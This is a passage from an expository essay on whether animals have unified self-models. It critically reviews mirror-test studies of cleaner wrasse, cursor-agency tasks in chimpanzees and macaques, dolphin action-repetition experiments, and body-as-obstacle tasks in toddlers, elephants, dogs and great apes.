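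Some psychologists distinguish public self-awareness, attention to things about oneself that others can also see, from private self-awareness, attention to one's own emotions, memories, intentions and other inner states. In 2019 the Osaka group declined to call the wrasse self-aware. After the photograph experiments, it argued that the fish have private self-awareness because they use a mental image of their own face and a mental image is an inner state.

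That step does not work, because the image may be inside the fish's head, but it shows a face, which any other wrasse can see. Wrasses also remember their neighbours' faces, and an animal can use a memory without noticing that it has one. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, objects that the experiments provide no direct evidence of an image, and that some mechanism nobody has thought of might produce the same behaviour. Even if the image exists, he argues, it would be only one tiny aspect of private self-awareness.

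The marked photographs do support the more modest claim that a wrasse has information about itself that guides what it does, which counts as part of a self-model. A wrasse that sees a parasite on a particular face and scrapes its own throat has connected a remembered appearance with a place on its body and a movement that reaches that place.

Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024), in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size*, concede that the remembered face might be a by-product of the wrasse's skill at recognising others. They therefore looked at body size, which usually decides who wins a fight between wrasses. Fifteen fish saw photographs of strangers that were 10 percent larger than themselves, the same size or 10 percent smaller. At first they displayed aggressively at all three. Eight then spent a week with a mirror, and afterwards displayed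 for less time at the larger and same-sized strangers than at the smaller ones. The seven fish without a mirror stayed aggressive. The mirror group also swam back and forth between picture and mirror, most often when the picture showed a larger fish.

This is the closest the wrasse research comes to testing a unified self-model, because something the fish learned about themselves at the mirror seems to have changed a decision about fighting. The statistics are fragile, though. The effect of picture size appears in a separate analysis of the eight mirror fish, where size explained 14 percent of the variation and differences between individuals explained 74 percent. The fish also knew roughly how big they were before they saw a mirror, since wrasses without mirror experience left alone pictures of fish 20 percent larger than themselves in preliminary trials.

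### Nine fish that had never seen a mirror

In *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) marked the fish before showing them a mirror, the reverse of the usual order, to find out when recognition happens. They put brown marks on the throats of nine wrasses that had never seen a mirror, uncovered a mirror the next morning and filmed the fish for eight hours a day over five days.

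Seven of the nine fish attacked the reflection, for a median of about nine minutes. They then mostly kept to the far end of the tank for a while. Next, all nine approached the mirror, lined themselves up with the image and gazed at it, sometimes while swimming away. The researchers classed these actions as contingency testing and counted 5 to 46 per fish.

Six fish scraped their throats within two hours of first seeing the mirror, and a seventh did so later. For those six, the median time from the last contingency test to the first scrape was about 10 minutes. The longest was 55 minutes, and the paper gives the shortest as 15 seconds in one place and two minutes in another. After they began scraping, none of the fish attacked or tested the reflection again.

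On the third and fourth days, three fish did something new. Each picked up a piece of shrimp, carried it 10 to 25 centimetres upwards and dropped it beside the mirror. The fish then followed the shrimp down, touching the glass with its mouth.

Sogawa and colleagues infer that the fish had a sense of self before they ever saw a mirror, because they think a wrasse is unlikely to acquire one quickly enough to start scraping so soon. But the fish only had to learn what the reflection was, and even the fastest had about half an hour to do it, in a small tank where an image that moved exactly as they did was almost always in view. The result rules out slow training over days, but not quick learning about mirrors by an animal that already knows where its throat is and how to scrape it. One could call that knowledge a prior sense of self, but it would be a sense of the body, which any fish that scrapes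 off parasites needs.

The group had also run almost the same experiment in 2022, when five of nine fish that were new to mirrors scraped within two hours. Gallup and Anderson had predicted that such animals should not respond to a mark, or should respond less, because they would not yet recognise themselves. Kohda and colleagues found that these fish scraped less often than experienced ones, but some started so early that the researchers thought the data could be used to argue for or against self-recognition. Three years later the group presented a very similar result as direct evidence for it. Timing alone can hardly settle the question if both slow and fast success count as evidence for self-recognition.

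All nine fish in the 2025 experiment had brown marks, so it had no comparison group with transparent or blue ones. A remark by Sogawa has also revived the argument about itching. The 2023 paper had maintained that wrasses cannot feel the mark, but in Osaka Metropolitan University's *Cleaner fish show intelligence typical of mammals* (2026), Sogawa suggests that the fish scraped quickly because they were "likely aware of something unusual on their body" before they could see it. If Sogawa is right, the mirror-naive fish were in much the same position as the implanted monkeys, and the best evidence against de Waal is again the fish that scraped when shown a photograph.

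Earlier papers described the fish's dashes and other odd movements at the mirror as contingency testing. In 2025 these movements appeared only after the fish had begun to scrape, so the group now calls them "mirror-exploring". The new interpretation may well be correct, but the change shows how hard it is to tell from a fish's movements what it is trying to find out.

Three of the nine fish dropped shrimp in front of the mirror. Sogawa and colleagues think the fish were testing how the mirror reflects objects other than themselves, and compare this with dolphins playing with bubbles in front of mirrors. But a fish may also have dropped its food by accident and chased the reflection. For comparison, the researchers watched five fish without a mirror, but for only two hours each, which is very little time to catch something the three fish did over several days. Even if the fish were experimenting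 deliberately, that would mainly be evidence of curiosity about mirrors.

### Results from one laboratory

According to the group's 2025 review, 37 of 38 wrasses had passed the standard test. Small samples are therefore no longer a good objection to the basic finding that wrasses scrape at brown marks when they have a mirror. But sample size is still a problem for the photograph, body-size and shrimp results, which each depend on ten fish or fewer.

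All of these experiments come from the same laboratory. New students carried out the 2022 replication, and second observers scored some of the videos without knowing the conditions, but neither precaution replaces replication by a separate team. The magpie result also seemed reliable until another group failed to repeat it. A useful replication would compare brown and blue marks in fish that have never seen a mirror, with observers scoring the scraping from video that hides the mark's colour.

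### Failed tests and marks that matter

If the Osaka group had marked the wrasse with blue plastic, every fish would have failed, and biologists would have added the species to the long list of animals thought not to recognise themselves. In their 2025 review, Kohda and colleagues use this to argue that many failures on that list are false negatives, because most researchers have used marks that mean nothing to the animal.

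The argument is sound as far as it goes. It makes a simple failure weak evidence against self-recognition, but an animal that fails still hasn't shown that it recognises itself. Some animals fail even when the mark plainly interests them. Carrion crows, for example, failed although they handled marks they could see directly. Marmosets are a clearer case. When researchers dabbed them with chocolate cream, a favourite food, the monkeys tried to eat it off the mirror.

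The marmosets also count against a bolder proposal in the review, that animals which use a mirror to find hidden food have already recognised themselves. The marmosets could find food this way, and Kohda and colleagues acknowledge that an animal may therefore have one ability without the other.

Choosing a mark that matters to the animal also has a drawback. The more a species is primed to react to a spot, the weaker its reaction is as evidence of curiosity about itself. Chimpanzees, by contrast, touch red dye that resembles nothing in particular. The wrasses were all caught as adults, after months or years of dealing with parasites, and nobody can yet raise them in a laboratory to see how a fish without that experience would respond.

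### Small brain, capable fish

The wrasse's brain is of ordinary size for a fish of its family and build, but its behaviour is complex. A cleaner may deal with clients 2,000 or more times a day, and each time it must choose between eating parasites and risking a bite of the client's mucus, which it prefers. It gives better service to a client that has recently chased it for cheating. In experiments, wrasses have also waited for a larger reward instead of taking a smaller one immediately, and adjusted their behaviour to what another fish could see. The mirror experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that passing the test does not require a large brain than that it does not require intelligence.

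That leaves two ways to read the result. Perhaps recognising oneself requires little general intelligence, and a fish can do it if it is good at recognising faces and has a reason to inspect its skin. Or perhaps the mark test measures something narrower than a self-model. Evidence from humans supports the second reading, since passing the mirror test and having other kinds of self-knowledge evidently do not always occur together. *The Self Course*, a review of research on the self, points out that people who cannot recognise faces fail the test although their self-awareness is intact. Children pass it long before they understand that others can hold false beliefs.

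The evidence favours holding both readings. The wrasse probably connects a reflected or remembered image with its own body, which doesn't require a large brain, and this connection is only one component of a unified self-model. Passing the mark test is then evidence of only that component in apes too. Alex Jordan, one of the researchers on the 2019 study, says in Sierra Club's *"Self-Aware" Fish Raise Questions About Animal Cognition* that the result does not make the wrasse as intelligent as a chimpanzee, but that the mark test cannot tell the two apart.

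Chimpanzees explore their own bodies in mirrors and even, as de Waal describes, in the lenses of his sunglasses, whereas wrasses have so far used what they see of themselves to deal with parasites and size up rivals.

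## Tests of whether chimpanzees, monkeys and dolphins know what they caused

To recognize itself in a mirror, an animal may need to notice that the image moves when it does, but the mirror also shows it a face, which many animals treat as a rival's. Psychologists can remove the face by using a cursor on a screen. The animal moves one cursor while another, the distractor, moves at the same time. It then gets food if it picks the cursor it controlled.

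In the cursor task, the animal makes its choice after the movement, so some trace of the match between hand and cursor has to outlast the movement and guide a different action, such as touching the screen. The signal that quiets a cricket's hearing, by contrast, is needed only during each chirp.

### Three chimpanzees with a trackball

Takaaki Kaneko and Masaki Tomonaga of Kyoto University published the best-known version in *The perception of self-agency in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (2011). They adapted a test for people with schizophrenia, who sometimes feel that they do not control their own actions. Three adult females learned to steer a white cursor onto green rectangles by rolling a trackball, a ball in a socket that works like a computer mouse. While training them, the researchers sometimes lay on the floor to get them to look at the trackball, according to Live Science's *Amazing!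 Chimps Play Video Games and Grasp Who's Who*.

Kaneko and Tomonaga then added an identical white cursor that replayed the same chimpanzee's movements from an earlier game, so it had her usual speed and wobbles. The game ended when she hit a target or ran out of time. She then touched one of the cursors to claim a piece of apple or a raisin.

Banguet and Hood (2011) report in *I control therefore I am* that all three chimpanzees scored above 90 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Live Science gives a figure of 99 percent. A chimpanzee guessing on 100 choices would get 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 90 would be eight standard deviations above chance. Even with only 20 choices per session, she would guess 18 or more correctly in only about one session in 5,000.

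So the chimpanzees had found some difference between the cursors, but it could have been a visual one. Perhaps the live cursor tended to move towards the current target while the replay moved towards an old one. A chimpanzee could learn to get food by picking the cursor that moved towards the current target, just as she could learn to pick a red button, without using any information about her own hand.

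The follow-up experiment dealt with this by disconnecting the trackball in some games. One cursor then repeated a path that the chimpanzee had steered earlier, and the other repeated the path of an earlier decoy. Both cursors moved just as they had in a normal game but no longer responded to her, so she should have done badly only if she had been comparing their movements with her own rather than choosing by appearance. Kaneko and Tomonaga concluded that simple associations with what was on the screen could not explain the chimpanzees' success.

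The last experiment used only the best performer. The researchers made her cursor lag behind the trackball, or rotated its direction so that, for example, rolling the ball straight ahead moved the cursor at an angle. Live Science reports that her performance fell below chance. Kaneko suggested that several things people hardly notice may disrupt a chimpanzee's sense of agency. That is possible, but one chimpanzee is weak evidence for a difference between species.

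### Chimpanzees judge by the goal more than by the path

A chimpanzee steering a cursor towards a target might recognise the cursor she controls by where it ends up or by how it moves on the way. Kaneko and Tomonaga (2012), in *Relative contributions of goal representation and kinematic information to self-monitoring*, separated these cues. In some games, a distractor cursor headed for the chimpanzee's target, but its movements did not match hers. The chimpanzees then found it hard to tell whether they were controlling it. People did well whether or not the distractor shared their target.

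Kaneko's project summary for KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, describes later work in which chimpanzees used the path to correct their movements as they made them, but hardly used it to judge which cursor was theirs. Kaneko suspects that the two species differ at the stage where a mismatch between prediction and result reaches awareness.

This is one of the more useful findings about whether self-models are unified, whatever the truth about awareness. The system that steers a chimpanzee's hand receives detailed information about how a movement is going, but little of that information seems to reach the chimpanzee's decision about who was in control. In a fully unified self-model, the same information would be available to both.

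People do seem to keep track of the steps between an action and its result. In *The Sense of Agency as Tracking Control*, Caspar, Desantis and colleagues (2016) taught volunteers that moving each of two fingers produced a different tone. Later, each movement also made a robot hand move either the same finger or the wrong one. The researchers used the perceived delay between action and tone as an indirect measure of agency, since people tend to perceive an action and its effect as close together in time. The expected tone made the delay seem shorter, but only when the robot had moved the same finger as the volunteer. This supports Kaneko's contrast between the species only loosely, because judging a delay is very different from choosing a cursor.

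### Rhesus macaques and the cursor that moved the opposite way

The psychologist Justin Couchman gave a similar task to rhesus macaques, which fail the ordinary mirror test. In *Self-agency in rhesus monkeys*, Couchman (2012) trained monkeys and people to move a cursor with a joystick while a distractor partly matched their movements. Four male monkeys and 40 students took part, according to University at Buffalo's *Rhesus Monkeys Have a Form of Self Awareness* (2011). After a few seconds, participants had to pick out their own cursor from options that included the distractor. Both species did so more often than chance.

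A partly matching distractor makes the task hard but doesn't show what the monkeys noticed. Couchman therefore varied the distractor in a later study with six macaques, which he describes in Pacific Standard's *The Monkeys Know What’s Up*. The distractor either partly matched the joystick, moved at random, or moved in the opposite direction, going left when the monkey pushed right. The monkeys again did better than chance, and they did best when the distractor moved opposite to the joystick.

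Couchman uses this result to argue that the monkeys were not simply watching the screen. The opposite cursor starts and stops with the monkey's own cursor and travels just as far, so the monkey cannot use speed, timing or distance to tell them apart. The difference is whether the cursor moves in the direction the monkey pushed. In the same study, students also had to pick out distractors using visual cues alone, and Couchman concluded that both monkeys and humans combine what they see with information about what they are doing.

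He goes further and says that the monkeys reported their actions with "mental awareness of their intentions". The results do not require such awareness, because an efference copy would be enough for a monkey to tell the two cursors apart.

### Detecting a match without knowing the cause

The main alternative explanation is that the animal detects a correlation between its movement and an image, and picks the image that matches best, without representing itself as a cause. *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, a framework for comparing such tests across species, warns that apparent effects of agency may overlap with sensitivity to contingencies (regular links between events) and with ordinary learning from rewards.

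In a simple version of this alternative, the animal compares the direction of its hand with the direction of each cursor at each moment. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. A cursor's match score is the average of this cosine over a game, and this version predicts that the animal will pick the cursor with the highest score.

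| Cursor's movement | Match score |
|---|---|
| Exactly with the hand | 1 |
| Turned 45 degrees from the hand | 0.71 |
| Partly matching the hand | between 0 and 1 |
| Unrelated to the hand | about 0 |
| Exactly opposite to the hand | −1 |

The correlation between an animal's movements and its own cursor is about 1 higher than with an unrelated cursor and 2 higher than with one that moves the opposite way. An animal that finds its cursor by matching it to its own movements should therefore do best when the other cursor moves the opposite way, as Couchman's macaques did. His experiment is evidence that the monkeys didn't use vision alone, but monkeys that matched movements would produce the same result.

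Another problem with the opposite cursor is that the monkey also causes its movements, since it moves left because the monkey pushed right. The correct cursor is the one that moved the same way as the monkey's hand, so strictly speaking the task tests matching rather than causation. Kaneko and Tomonaga's replay is a better distractor because nothing the chimpanzee did during the game affected it.

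The replay and the disconnected trackball both weaken purely visual explanations. They are much weaker evidence against the explanation that the animal matches the cursor's movements to its hand's, because an animal doing this would also prefer the live cursor to a replay and do poorly when neither cursor followed its hand. The delays and turned directions show that time and space both matter to the comparison, but they would matter to any system that matches movements, so these results don't settle the question either.

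Matching movements alone does not easily explain why the chimpanzees were confused when the distractor went to their own target. An animal that compares only movements should not care much where the distractor is going. The chimpanzees seem to have compared the result with what they were trying to do. They could instead have learned to choose whichever cursor reaches the target. The test with the disconnected trackball counts against that if the targets were where they had been in the original game, because one of the replayed cursors would then still have reached its target. A goal-based judgement might also explain why the best chimpanzee did worse than chance with a distorted cursor. If she steered it badly, the replay may have looked more like the movement she had intended.

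In *Launch! Self-agency as a Discriminative Cue for Humans (Homo sapiens) and Monkeys*, Smith, Shaw and colleagues (2021) had people and macaques sort events on a screen by whether their own response controlled a launch. Neither group was told this rule, so they had to discover it by trial and error. Afterwards the researchers asked the people to describe the categories. Those who did not mention their own control had rarely scored above chance. Among those who did, accuracy depended heavily on the time between the button press and the launch. The macaques' scores were similar to the people's and varied with timing in a similar way.

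The people who succeeded tended to be those who had the idea of control, even though everyone had seen the same kinds of events. The monkeys may have had a similar idea, but an animal that only detects correlations would also be sensitive to timing, and the monkeys could not describe what they had learned. The study makes it more plausible that macaques have a sense of agency, but it does not rule out the simpler explanation.

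Cirillo, Ferrucci and colleagues (2018) recorded neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements, while macaques interacted with a human partner. Most of the neurons whose activity reflected an upcoming choice did so only for the monkey's choices or only for the human's. Because there is no movement to match with an on-screen image before a choice, the macaque brain must have another way to distinguish its own planned actions from someone else's. But nobody has shown that macaques use these neurons to tell which cursor they control.

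A better experiment would use a motor to roll the trackball under a chimpanzee's passive fingers, so that she felt a movement matching the cursor's without having sent a command. She should treat the cursor as her own if she relies on matching felt movement to images, but not if she relies on her own commands.

Even if the matching explanation is right, the animals have a self-model in the sense used here. To match a cursor with its hand, an animal needs information about what its hand is doing, and it uses that information to choose. But matching may require only a limited self-model, so it is risky to read the chimpanzee result as evidence of "the sense of being an independent agent", as Kaneko and Tomonaga do.

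### Why can macaques find their cursor but not themselves?

Even if macaques can match an image to their own movements, they fail the mirror test, which Couchman attributes to their social life. Rhesus society relies on threat and intimidation, and a macaque's instinct is to attack the animal in the mirror. A cursor has no face, so it doesn't provoke this reaction.

This is probably part of the answer, but even macaques that have got used to a mirror and stopped threatening it don't use it to find marks. The mirror task also requires more after the match. A macaque that has identified its cursor only has to select it, but one that has matched the animal in the mirror with itself still has to work out where the spot is on its own head, and it has to care about the spot.

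Training is the other big difference between the tests. The cursor monkeys were trained at length with joysticks and food rewards, while the standard mirror test gives no reward. Macaques that researchers trained at a mirror with a laser did learn to touch marks on their faces. Gallup's objection to coaching applies to the cursor task too, but a trained monkey still has to use information about its own movement to find the right cursor.

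The mirror test therefore fails to detect an ability that macaques have. Mitchell's proposal that animals pass by matching the movements they feel to the movements they see also cannot be complete, because macaques can do this with a cursor but still fail the mirror test. This difference is some evidence against a unified self-model in macaques. If they could use information about their own movements in all their behaviour, they should be able to apply it to a reflection without special training. The evidence would be stronger if the difference persisted when macaques had equal training and equally attractive rewards with the cursor and the mirror.

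### Dolphins that did it again

The cursor task requires an animal to remember which image it controlled, but doesn't test whether it remembers what it did. Research at the University of Hawaiʻi tested this in dolphins. Mercado, Murray and colleagues reported in *Memory for recent actions in the bottlenosed dolphin (tursiops truncatus)* (1998) that they had taught two dolphins a hand gesture meaning "repeat the last thing you did".

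The dolphins practised the rule with four behaviours and could then apply it to another 32 that they had never had to repeat. A dolphin that had only learned to link the gesture with particular actions, such as a certain jump, could not have done this. To apply the rule to any action, a dolphin must have a record of the action it has just performed and be able to turn that record back into movement.

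A dolphin told to jump and then to repeat might remember the jump signal, rather than her own jump, and obey it again. The researchers therefore gave one dolphin two repeat commands in a row. Before the second, the most recent signal she had seen was "repeat", which does not identify a particular action. She could still have remembered the original signal, so this control reduces the problem but does not remove it.

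In another task, where remembering commands is less helpful, trainers gave three bottlenose dolphins credit only for behaviour they had not already performed in the session. To succeed, a dolphin had to keep track of what it had done and then do something else. Sometimes the dolphins came up with a completely new behaviour. They varied a good deal in how they did the task, so a claim based on two dolphins may not apply to dolphins in general.

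Dolphins seem to remember their past movements better than the circumstances of those movements. In a follow-up to the repetition study, a dolphin had to repeat 18 new actions that she could have performed on more than one object. She scored above chance but lower than in earlier tests, and she seemed to have trouble remembering which object she had used.

These results show a link between action and memory, which is a different link within a self-model from the one shown in the cursor experiments. The link is flexible, since an arbitrary gesture can prompt a dolphin to repeat almost any recent action. The results do not show that dolphins see themselves as causes, because a dolphin only has to remember a jump to repeat it, and does not have to judge whether it or someone else produced an event.

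Dogs and rats can do something similar. Eduardo Mercado, one of the dolphin researchers, later helped teach dogs to repeat an action when they heard "again" and saw a hand gesture. University at Buffalo's *Study* (2022) reports that the dogs had first learned simple commands, such as spinning in a circle or lying down, and that the researchers then tested the repeat rule on actions the dogs had never had to repeat. In an older experiment, four rats could each get food by pressing the lever that matched what they had just been doing, such as rearing up, walking or keeping still. Each rat chose the correct lever more often than expected by chance for at least three behaviours.

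The rats' task was less demanding than the dolphins', because the rats only had to choose a lever based on what they had just done and did not have to repeat the action. But if even rats can use their own behaviour as information, this part of a self-model is probably common among mammals. Dolphins and primates may then have inherited it from a shared ancestor, which would make its presence in them poor evidence that intelligence produced it separately in each lineage.

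## Tests of whether animals know their own size, weight and position

Mirrors and cursors give an animal an image to compare with its own movements, but it rarely has one outside the laboratory. A dog at a hole in a fence, or an ape about to step onto a thin branch, has to judge its own size or weight without such an image. Researchers study this knowledge with *body-as-obstacle tasks*, which an animal can solve only by moving its own body out of the way, and with openings that are too small for some bodies but not for others. Neither test requires an animal to be interested in its own appearance, so both are fairer than mirror tests to animals that rely mainly on smell.

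### Toddlers who stand on what they want

The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget watched his 18-month-old daughter tug at a rag while she was standing on it. She apparently did not understand that her own weight was holding it down, though she soon learned to step off first. *Cultural differences in self-recognition* (Ross, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this problem that Chris Moore's team developed in 2007. They attached a mat to the axle of a toy shopping trolley, stood each toddler on the mat and encouraged the child to push the trolley to their mother. The trolley would not move until the child stepped off the mat. More 21-month-olds than 15-month-olds managed this. Western children typically begin to recognise themselves in mirrors between 18 and 24 months, so the two abilities appear at about the same age.

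Toddlers learn so much at that age that the timing alone means little. But *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success* (Dale and Plotnik, 2017) reports that in Moore's study, children who did better with the trolley were also more likely to pass the mirror test, even after accounting for age. This link disappeared when a heavy object, rather than the child, held the mat down. This is useful evidence for a shared self-model, because the two tasks about the self were linked and the mirror test was not linked to a similar task about an object. However, the link was only moderate, and the heavy-object task may have been too easy to reveal differences between children, since the 15-month-olds did as well on it as the 21-month-olds.

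Ross and colleagues gave both tasks to children aged 15 to 18 months in rural Zambia, Dundee and Istanbul. The Scottish and Turkish children did better than the Zambians on the mirror task, while the Zambian and Turkish children did better than the Scots on the trolley task. Among the 74 children who completed both tasks, passing one was unrelated to passing the other (φ = 0.006, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one). Opposite patterns in different countries could have hidden a real link, so the researchers also checked each country separately. They again found no significant link, but with only 21 to 29 children per country, they could easily have missed a moderate one.

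Even knowledge of one's own body may have several parts. In *The Head Bone's Connected to the Neck Bone*, Brownell, Nichols and colleagues (2010) tested 61 children aged about 20 or 30 months. The researchers tested the children's knowledge of their own size by offering them doll's clothes and a choice between a door they could crawl through and one only 10 centimetres wide. They tested the children's knowledge of where their body parts were by asking them to put a sticker on the spot where they had seen an adult wear one. Children who were good at one kind of task were not especially good at the other. Children who did better on either kind also tended to do better on mirror recognition and other standard measures of self-awareness, but only because older children did better at everything.

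Brain damage can separate these abilities in adults too. Brownell and colleagues describe patients who cannot point to their own elbow or chin when asked, although they can find body parts on animals. Such patients can usually dress and move about without trouble, so the knowledge that guides ordinary movement can survive when the ability to locate a named part is lost.

Some experimental evidence also suggests that information about the body contributes to mirror recognition. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Recognition of Self in the Mirror Is Spurred by Touch* reports that babies whom researchers prompted to touch their own faces recognised themselves in a mirror earlier than babies who were not prompted. This is stronger evidence of a connection than two abilities appearing at the same age, because the researchers changed the babies' experience of touch and then saw a difference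 in a visual task.

### "I am standing on it" or "it is stuck"

Dale and Plotnik adapted the trolley task for 12 female Asian elephants in Thailand. They tied a stick to a two-metre rubber mat. Each elephant walked onto the mat, picked up the stick and tried to pass it to a person in front of her. She could do this only after getting off the mat.

The researchers added two control conditions. In one, the stick was not tied to the mat, so an elephant that had only learned to leave the mat before handing over a stick would still leave it. In the other, a person tugged on the mat while the elephant passed flip-flops from one side to the other. This tested whether elephants leave because a moving mat is uncomfortable. The elephants left the mat far more often when the stick was tied to it than in either control. Six of the 12 elephants succeeded on their first trial.

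Neither control shows whether an elephant understood that her own body was the obstacle. She might leave the mat whenever a stick does not move, perhaps to get a better grip. To test this, the researchers would have needed to fix the stick to something else, but they could not find anything too heavy for an elephant to move.

Dogs are more manageable. Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues (2021), in *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle*, asked pet dogs to hand their owners a toy tied to the mat they were standing on. In the most important control, they hooked the toy to the ground at the edge of the mat instead. The two arrangements looked alike, and in both the dog pulled without getting the toy, but only in the first would leaving the mat help. (Six strong dogs pulled the hook out of the ground, and the researchers had to exclude them.)

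The table shows how often the animals left the mat. The elephant figures cover all 48 trials in each condition, while the dog figures cover only the first.

| Condition | Elephants | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Object tied to the mat | 88% | 84% (27 of 32) |
| Object fixed to the ground | – | 44% (14 of 32) |
| Object loose | 7% | 10% (5 of 49) |
| Person tugs the mat | 25% | 10% (5 of 49) |

The dogs also left sooner when the toy was tied to the mat, and more often had the toy in their mouths as they left. Lenkei and colleagues conclude that dogs understand when their own body is in the way. The difference between 27 dogs and 14 is good evidence that dogs do not just walk off whenever a toy is stuck.

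However, dogs may simply step off when they feel their own pulling move the mat, without knowing anything about their weight. They feel the mat lift under their paws when they pull a toy tied to it, but not when they pull a toy fixed to the ground. When a person tugged the mat, the dogs felt it move but were not pulling anything. This explanation would still require dogs to distinguish their own effect on the mat from someone else's, much as an efference copy does. To test it, a researcher could fix the toy to the ground and have a hidden motor lift the mat each time the dog pulled. A dog that understood the problem should ignore the lift and stay put, whereas a dog that relied on the sensation should step off.

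Success on the first trial does not exclude trial and error either. Dogs had 30 seconds and elephants a minute, long enough to pull, move around and discover that the toy or stick comes free. A dog that kept hold of the toy when it was fixed to the ground could not walk far, so Lenkei and colleagues also timed when the dogs' hind feet left the mat. Over all four trials, the hind feet left sooner when the toy was tied to the mat than when it was fixed to the ground, but the times did not differ significantly in the first trial.

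Dogs do not pass the mirror mark test, so their success in body-awareness tests is an example of knowledge about the body without visual self-recognition. How strongly it bears on whether dogs have a unified self-model depends on why they fail the mirror test. Lenkei and colleagues suspect that sight is the wrong sense for testing them.

### Will it fit?

Other experiments test whether animals know their own size. According to *Influence of agility training on body-size and object solidity perception* (2026), an animal that knows its size should choose larger gaps when it can, change its posture as the gaps get smaller, and hesitate before small ones.

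Choosing the larger of two gaps is weak evidence that an animal knows its own size, because "take the bigger one" works for an animal of any size. Offering a single opening and measuring hesitation is more informative. *Body size awareness matters when dogs decide whether to detour an obstacle* describes an experiment of this kind in which dogs approached openings that were too small for them more slowly than openings that were large enough. In *Body Awareness Does Not Need a Pedigree*, Dobos and Pongrácz (2025) put a reward behind a transparent fence with either a comfortable opening or one that the dog could only just get through. Mixed-breed dogs took their own size into account when deciding whether to use the opening or walk round. But dogs that paid close attention to a person demonstrating the long way round were more likely to go that way, even when the opening was large, so they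 evidently do not always act on what they know about their size.

Cats seem to use knowledge of their own size selectively. Péter Pongrácz found in 2024 that they hesitated before uncomfortably low openings, but not before narrow ones. *Wistar Male Rats (Rattus norvegicus domestica) Are Aware of Their Dimensions* (2024) reports that rats also take their own size into account, and lists ferrets, hooded crows and budgerigars among other animals that show signs of this ability. It says only that snakes "most probably" have it.

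Learning during the experiment could explain the results for snakes and ferrets more easily than those for other animals. Khvatov, Sokolov and Kharitonov (2019) conclude only that snakes "may acquire" awareness of their limits while trying to hide in a shelter, and Khvatov's team describes ferrets in similar terms. *Hooded Crows (Corvus cornix) May Be Aware of Their Own Body Size* (2021), by the same team, sets a stricter standard, that an animal should solve such a problem spontaneously, without special training.

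Spontaneous success is better evidence, but an adult animal has practiced with gaps all its life. A dog may have learned that openings below a certain height scrape its back, and a habit of slowing down before them would produce the results above. Such a habit contains information about the dog's size, so it is a self-model, and even bumblebees have something similar for judging gaps. For the self-model to be unified, that information must also be available outside the habit. Researchers could test this by letting a dog get used to a bulky harness among furniture, then seeing whether, still wearing it, the dog hesitates at a hole in a fence that it used to run through.

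Louis Herman's group in Hawaiʻi came closer to testing this kind of flexibility by teaching a bottlenose dolphin gestures for nine parts of her body. A trainer could then ask her to touch an object with the named part or to display that part. A dolphin that had learned a separate trick for each gesture would have trouble when the same gesture called for a different action, so her success suggests that she had information about the part itself and could use it in more than one way. But the study tested only one intensively trained animal, and knowing where a body part is does not imply knowing how wide one's body is, as the toddlers with stickers and doll's clothes showed.

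### The same apes with a mirror and a box

Researchers need to test the same individuals on both mirror recognition and knowledge of their own bodies to find out whether the two abilities depend on shared information. Vanhooland and colleagues did this with 15 chimpanzees and 11 gorillas at a zoo in Arnhem, in the Netherlands. They expected chimpanzees that recognised themselves in the mirror to do better at a body-as-obstacle task, partly because of a hypothesis that climbing with a heavy body led great apes to evolve a self-concept.

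For the mirror task, the researchers left small oval mirrors in the enclosures, one per ape, so that no ape could monopolize them. The apes had transparent plastic pieces of the same shape in the first and fourth weeks, and the mirrors in the second and third. The researchers counted how often each ape touched, scratched or groomed itself while looking into the mirror. They did not follow this with a mark test.

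The gorillas handled the mirrors and plastic pieces for about 12 hours, compared with 82 minutes for the chimpanzees, and often held them up to their eyes. But two chimpanzees produced 26 of the 27 mirror-guided acts, 22 by Erika and four by Tushi. The other act came from a gorilla and was too brief to convince the researchers. Erika used the mirror to inspect a small abscess on her nose and try to drain it. This was a very convincing use of a mirror, but it also means that the abscess accounts for part of her score.

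The second task used a wooden box, 50 centimetres along each side, with a food dispenser inside and a lid on top. An ape had to hold the lid open to get the food, and the researchers refilled the box by remote control once the lid had closed. The apes first learned to use it on the ground. Then the researchers put it in three places, for eight sessions each:

1. **On the ground**, where an ape could stand beside the box and lift the lid.
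2. **Hanging from ropes**, where an ape could sit on the flat top, and so hold the lid shut, or on the less stable ropes beside it.
3. **On a pole**, where an ape had to climb onto the box to reach the lid, then get off the lid to open it.

Afterwards the apes received a control box with holes in the top and side, which they could empty while sitting on it.

Chimpanzees and gorillas did equally well. On the pole, chimpanzees succeeded in 98.3 percent of their attempts to open the lid, and gorillas in 96.7 percent. When the boxes hung from ropes, the apes spent less time on top of the box with the lid than the one with holes, as if avoiding a position that would get in their way.

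The apes may have understood the problem, but by the time they reached the pole they had plenty of experience with the lid. They also tried the box in groups, so they could learn from one another, and an ape standing on the lid could feel it push against its feet. Vanhooland and colleagues acknowledge all of this. The seating preference could have a similar explanation, since apes that had learned to lift the lid from beside the box would keep sitting there. The success rate therefore shows that apes can take their own weight off the lid, but not how they came to do it.

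### Why the missing correlation is weak evidence

Among the 21 apes in this analysis, the researchers found almost no correlation between an ape's number of mirror-guided acts and its success rate on the pole (*r* = 0.12, *p* = 0.59). At first sight, this suggests that recognising oneself and knowing that one's body is in the way are separate abilities.

But 22 of the 27 mirror-guided acts came from one chimpanzee, Erika, and most apes scored zero. If all three apes that produced such acts were in the analysis, Erika accounts for about 92 percent of the variation in mirror scores, measured as squared distances from the average. In that case, the correlation depends almost entirely on how well she opened a box.

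The box scores have the opposite problem, because nearly every ape was close to perfect and Erika had almost no room to do better than the others. If the scores of all 21 apes had the same average and spread as the chimpanzees' (98.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points), and the three apes with mirror-guided acts never failed to open the lid, the correlation would still be only about 0.13, almost exactly what Vanhooland and colleagues found. With data like these, a strong positive correlation was practically impossible, even if both abilities draw on a single self-model. Vanhooland and colleagues warn that the narrow range of scores may have led them to underestimate the link.

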